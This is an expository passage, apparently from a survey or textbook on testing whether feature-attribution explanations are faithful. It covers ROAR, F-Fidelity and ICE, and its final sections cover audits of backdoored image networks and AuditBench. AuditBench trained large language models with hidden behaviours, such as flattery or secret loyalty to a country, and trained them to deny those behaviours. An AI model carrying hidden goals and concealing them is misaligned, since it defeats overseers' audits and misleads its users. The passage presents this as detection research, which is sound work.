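Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of the input. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

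1. Compute importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels (for example, the top 30%) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.

One experiment shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining were due to the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images.

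In the ROAR test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Only two methods clearly beat random rankings, and both combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. The test also takes a lot of computation. Evaluating 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five runs each, required training 1,350 networks.

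The main objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the original model uses only the first. If ROAR removes that one, the new network learns to use the second and its accuracy stays the same, so a correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem with redundant features. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network. But accuracy may also fall because the new network would have used a removed feature that the original ignored.

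The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If an explanation picks out exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise the hole, so a precise explanation may look worse than a vague one.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR also gives better results to blurry explanations. Blurring a map of importance scores cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar test called ROAD, designed to reduce the problem with shapes, gave the blurred maps better results in 78 of 81.

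This is not conclusive, because blurring can remove noise from a map and so make its ranking more accurate. Song and colleagues' comparison of two random removals is stronger evidence. On photographs of 200 bird species, the retrained network was 71% accurate when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used any information about the network, so the gap was due entirely to the shape of the removed area.

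### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, replace retraining with a single round of fine-tuning that does not depend on any explanation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Remove a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest, never exceeding that share, and measure the drop in accuracy.
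3. Do the same with the features that it ranks lowest.

If the fine-tuning removed at most 10% of the pixels and an explanation marks 40% as important, the test removes at most a quarter of the marked pixels, chosen at random. The amount of damage is therefore similar to what the copy was fine-tuned on. Because the masks in the first step are random, their shapes carry no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation.

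To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and replaced more and more of each with noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The next table shows how well each test did this for image explanations from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, when the test removed the top-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and −1 means a completely reversed one.

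| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Removal without retraining | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, the usual test and ROAR both preferred noisier explanations when they removed the highest-ranked pixels. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed instead, both tests and F-Fidelity ranked the explanations correctly, so the choice of which pixels to remove mattered as much as the fine-tuning. On short film reviews with a small recurrent network, the usual test already ranked the explanations perfectly, so F-Fidelity had little room to improve.

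The check assumes that the original explanations were good. If Grad-CAM had already highlighted the wrong pixels, adding noise would not necessarily have made its explanations worse. F-Fidelity also shares a weakness with ROAR. Its fine-tuned copy is not the original model, although it should be much closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

### ICE: comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and compare the explanation with random choices of the same size. ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes the others and measures how much of the original prediction remains:

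$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, $x$ is the full text and $\varnothing$ is an empty one. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

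The test uses two replacement methods. Deletion removes the other tokens, which shortens the text. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that would reveal the label.

In one example, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

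| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |
| Verdict in the paper | faithful | weakly faithful |

Both texts contain the two chosen words. Adding "a" and "an" halved the retention, although neither word describes the film. But the second verdict appears to be a mistake, because a win rate of 68% counts as faithful under the paper's own thresholds. Win rates are also crude for such a short text. Five words form only ten pairs, so about one random pair in ten will be the explanation itself. ICE does not count that tie as a win, so even the best pair would win only about 90% of the time.

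The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). For explanations based on attention weights, changing the replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons.

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
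|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| LFM2 2.6B, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 was by far the largest of the 28 comparisons. The median gap was about 3 points, and three of the five changes of verdict came from gaps of less than 9. Retrieval infill usually gave lower win rates on short texts and higher ones on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little normal text. A third replacement, an "unknown word" token, had a larger effect, reducing the win rate from 59.8% to 12.9% in a smaller test with GPT-2. Basu and Chakraborty left this replacement out of the main experiment because it made the outputs degenerate.

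With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients, which sometimes gave the highest score to an opening "a" and ignored the adjectives. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so many of these explanations may have been about as good as random ones.

These experiments scored explanations from attention weights and gradients, not from LIME or SHAP. They are evidence of a problem with the perturbation test itself, which would also arise when testing LIME or SHAP. An appendix does test LIME on BERT. LIME's top words did significantly better than random words for 11.4% of the SST-2 sentences and for no examples in four other datasets. But the test used 100 random sets of words and corrected for testing up to 500 examples at once. With that correction, no example in a set of 500 counts as significant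 unless about 50 of them beat every random set, so LIME may still have worked on some examples in those four datasets.

*ERASER* reports scores for random rankings, although Basu and Chakraborty criticise it for not comparing its scores with random tokens. It does not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Comparing an explanation with random removals can change the conclusion. In tests on written reasoning, Llama 70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on one task but a win rate of only 19%, because removing random steps did more damage.

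The ICE paper argues that F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood perturbed inputs, while ICE tests the model people use. An audit should concern the deployed model, but that model still has to process unfamiliar text. Comparing with random sets cancels out the average damage from removal, but not the extra damage or benefit from a particular pattern of gaps. For example, keeping two neighbouring words may leave a more readable phrase than keeping two distant ones.

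People who train their own models can avoid this choice by fine-tuning on masked text before deployment, as Madsen and colleagues did, so that they test the same model they deploy. They can then search for the explanation with the best test score, as Hase and colleagues did.

### Testing the tests

Checking whether a test of faithfulness works requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create them by changing the facts stored in a language model. They edit one version of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, so a good test should score it higher for the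 first.

In an evaluation on four tasks, using models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, all seven faithfulness tests often failed to beat random guessing. One test, CC-SHAP, compares the SHAP scores for a model's answer with those for its explanation. Others damage the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

The explanations in this study were sentences, so the result doesn't directly apply to tests of importance scores. The main experiments also added the false fact to the prompt to change what the model believed, but a model may not fully adopt a fact that contradicts its training. If it answered from its original knowledge, the explanation treated as faithful would be wrong too. Still, the study shows why researchers should check a plausible test before using it to rank explanations.

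### Planting the evidence

Another way to avoid the circularity is to build a case in which researchers already know what matters and check whether the explanation identifies it. Carmichael and Scheirer did this with formulas whose contributions they could calculate. For language models, researchers can put decisive evidence in the prompt, as in the ContextCite experiment with hidden instructions.

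Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models a list of examples, all but one of which fitted two rules. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them. The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. The model then had to apply the rule to a new case. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task beforehand and kept only correct answers, to make it likely that the models had used the decisive example.

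Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Leave-one-out, which masked attention to one example at a time, generally found the decisive example more often than the other methods. They call this somewhat obvious, because removing that example makes the task impossible to solve. If the prompt had contained two decisive examples, leave-one-out could have missed both. Planting evidence avoids having to guess the right answer, but the design can still favour one kind of explanation.

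Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on them. No method was reliable across all tasks and models.

### Planting a fault

An auditor usually has to look for faults without knowing what they are. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such faults, using 24 deliberately altered ResNet-50 networks. Some had a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. Others had been trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, or without any images of a particular class. They compared each altered network's explanations with those of 12 normal networks. They counted a fault as detected if the altered network's explanations of 50 ordinary photographs differed more from the normal networks' explanations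 than any normal network's did.

All five methods tested detected networks with obviously abnormal training, whose accuracy was usually low anyway. None detected the networks with a missing class or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks, but when it explained images that contained the backdoor pattern, it distinguished them from ordinary images almost perfectly.

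Importance scores describe one input at a time, so they cannot reveal a backdoor pattern that is missing from every input the auditor looks at. An auditor who already has an image with the pattern can see the wrong prediction without an explanation, although the explanation may help locate the cause.

Denain and Steinhardt tested gradient-based and visualisation methods, not LIME or SHAP. They also note that a 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues found that most attribution methods could roughly locate a backdoor pattern but did not beat a simple baseline, a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat on average pixel error when the pattern covers only a small part of the image. Only occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had used in 2013, consistently beat it. Casper also argued that engineers had rarely learned anything from importance scores that they could not have learned by looking at how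 the model handled test examples.

### Hidden behaviour in large language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in much larger models. They used different training methods to produce 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

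The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internal activity helped with some targets but did worse overall than the best tools that only used prompts and responses. One tool, which altered internal activity to make the target more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

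None of the 13 sets of tools included LIME, SHAP or any other method that scores parts of the input, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about these methods, but it could be used to test them. The agent could choose a suspicious response, use one of the methods to score how much each sentence of the prompt contributed to it, and form its next hypothesis from the scores. Researchers could then compare the agent's success rate with the 35.5% for chat alone. The scores might help with behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, provided the agent had already found a prompt that triggered them.

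Even accurate scores might not improve the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. The agent sometimes used the tools too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.
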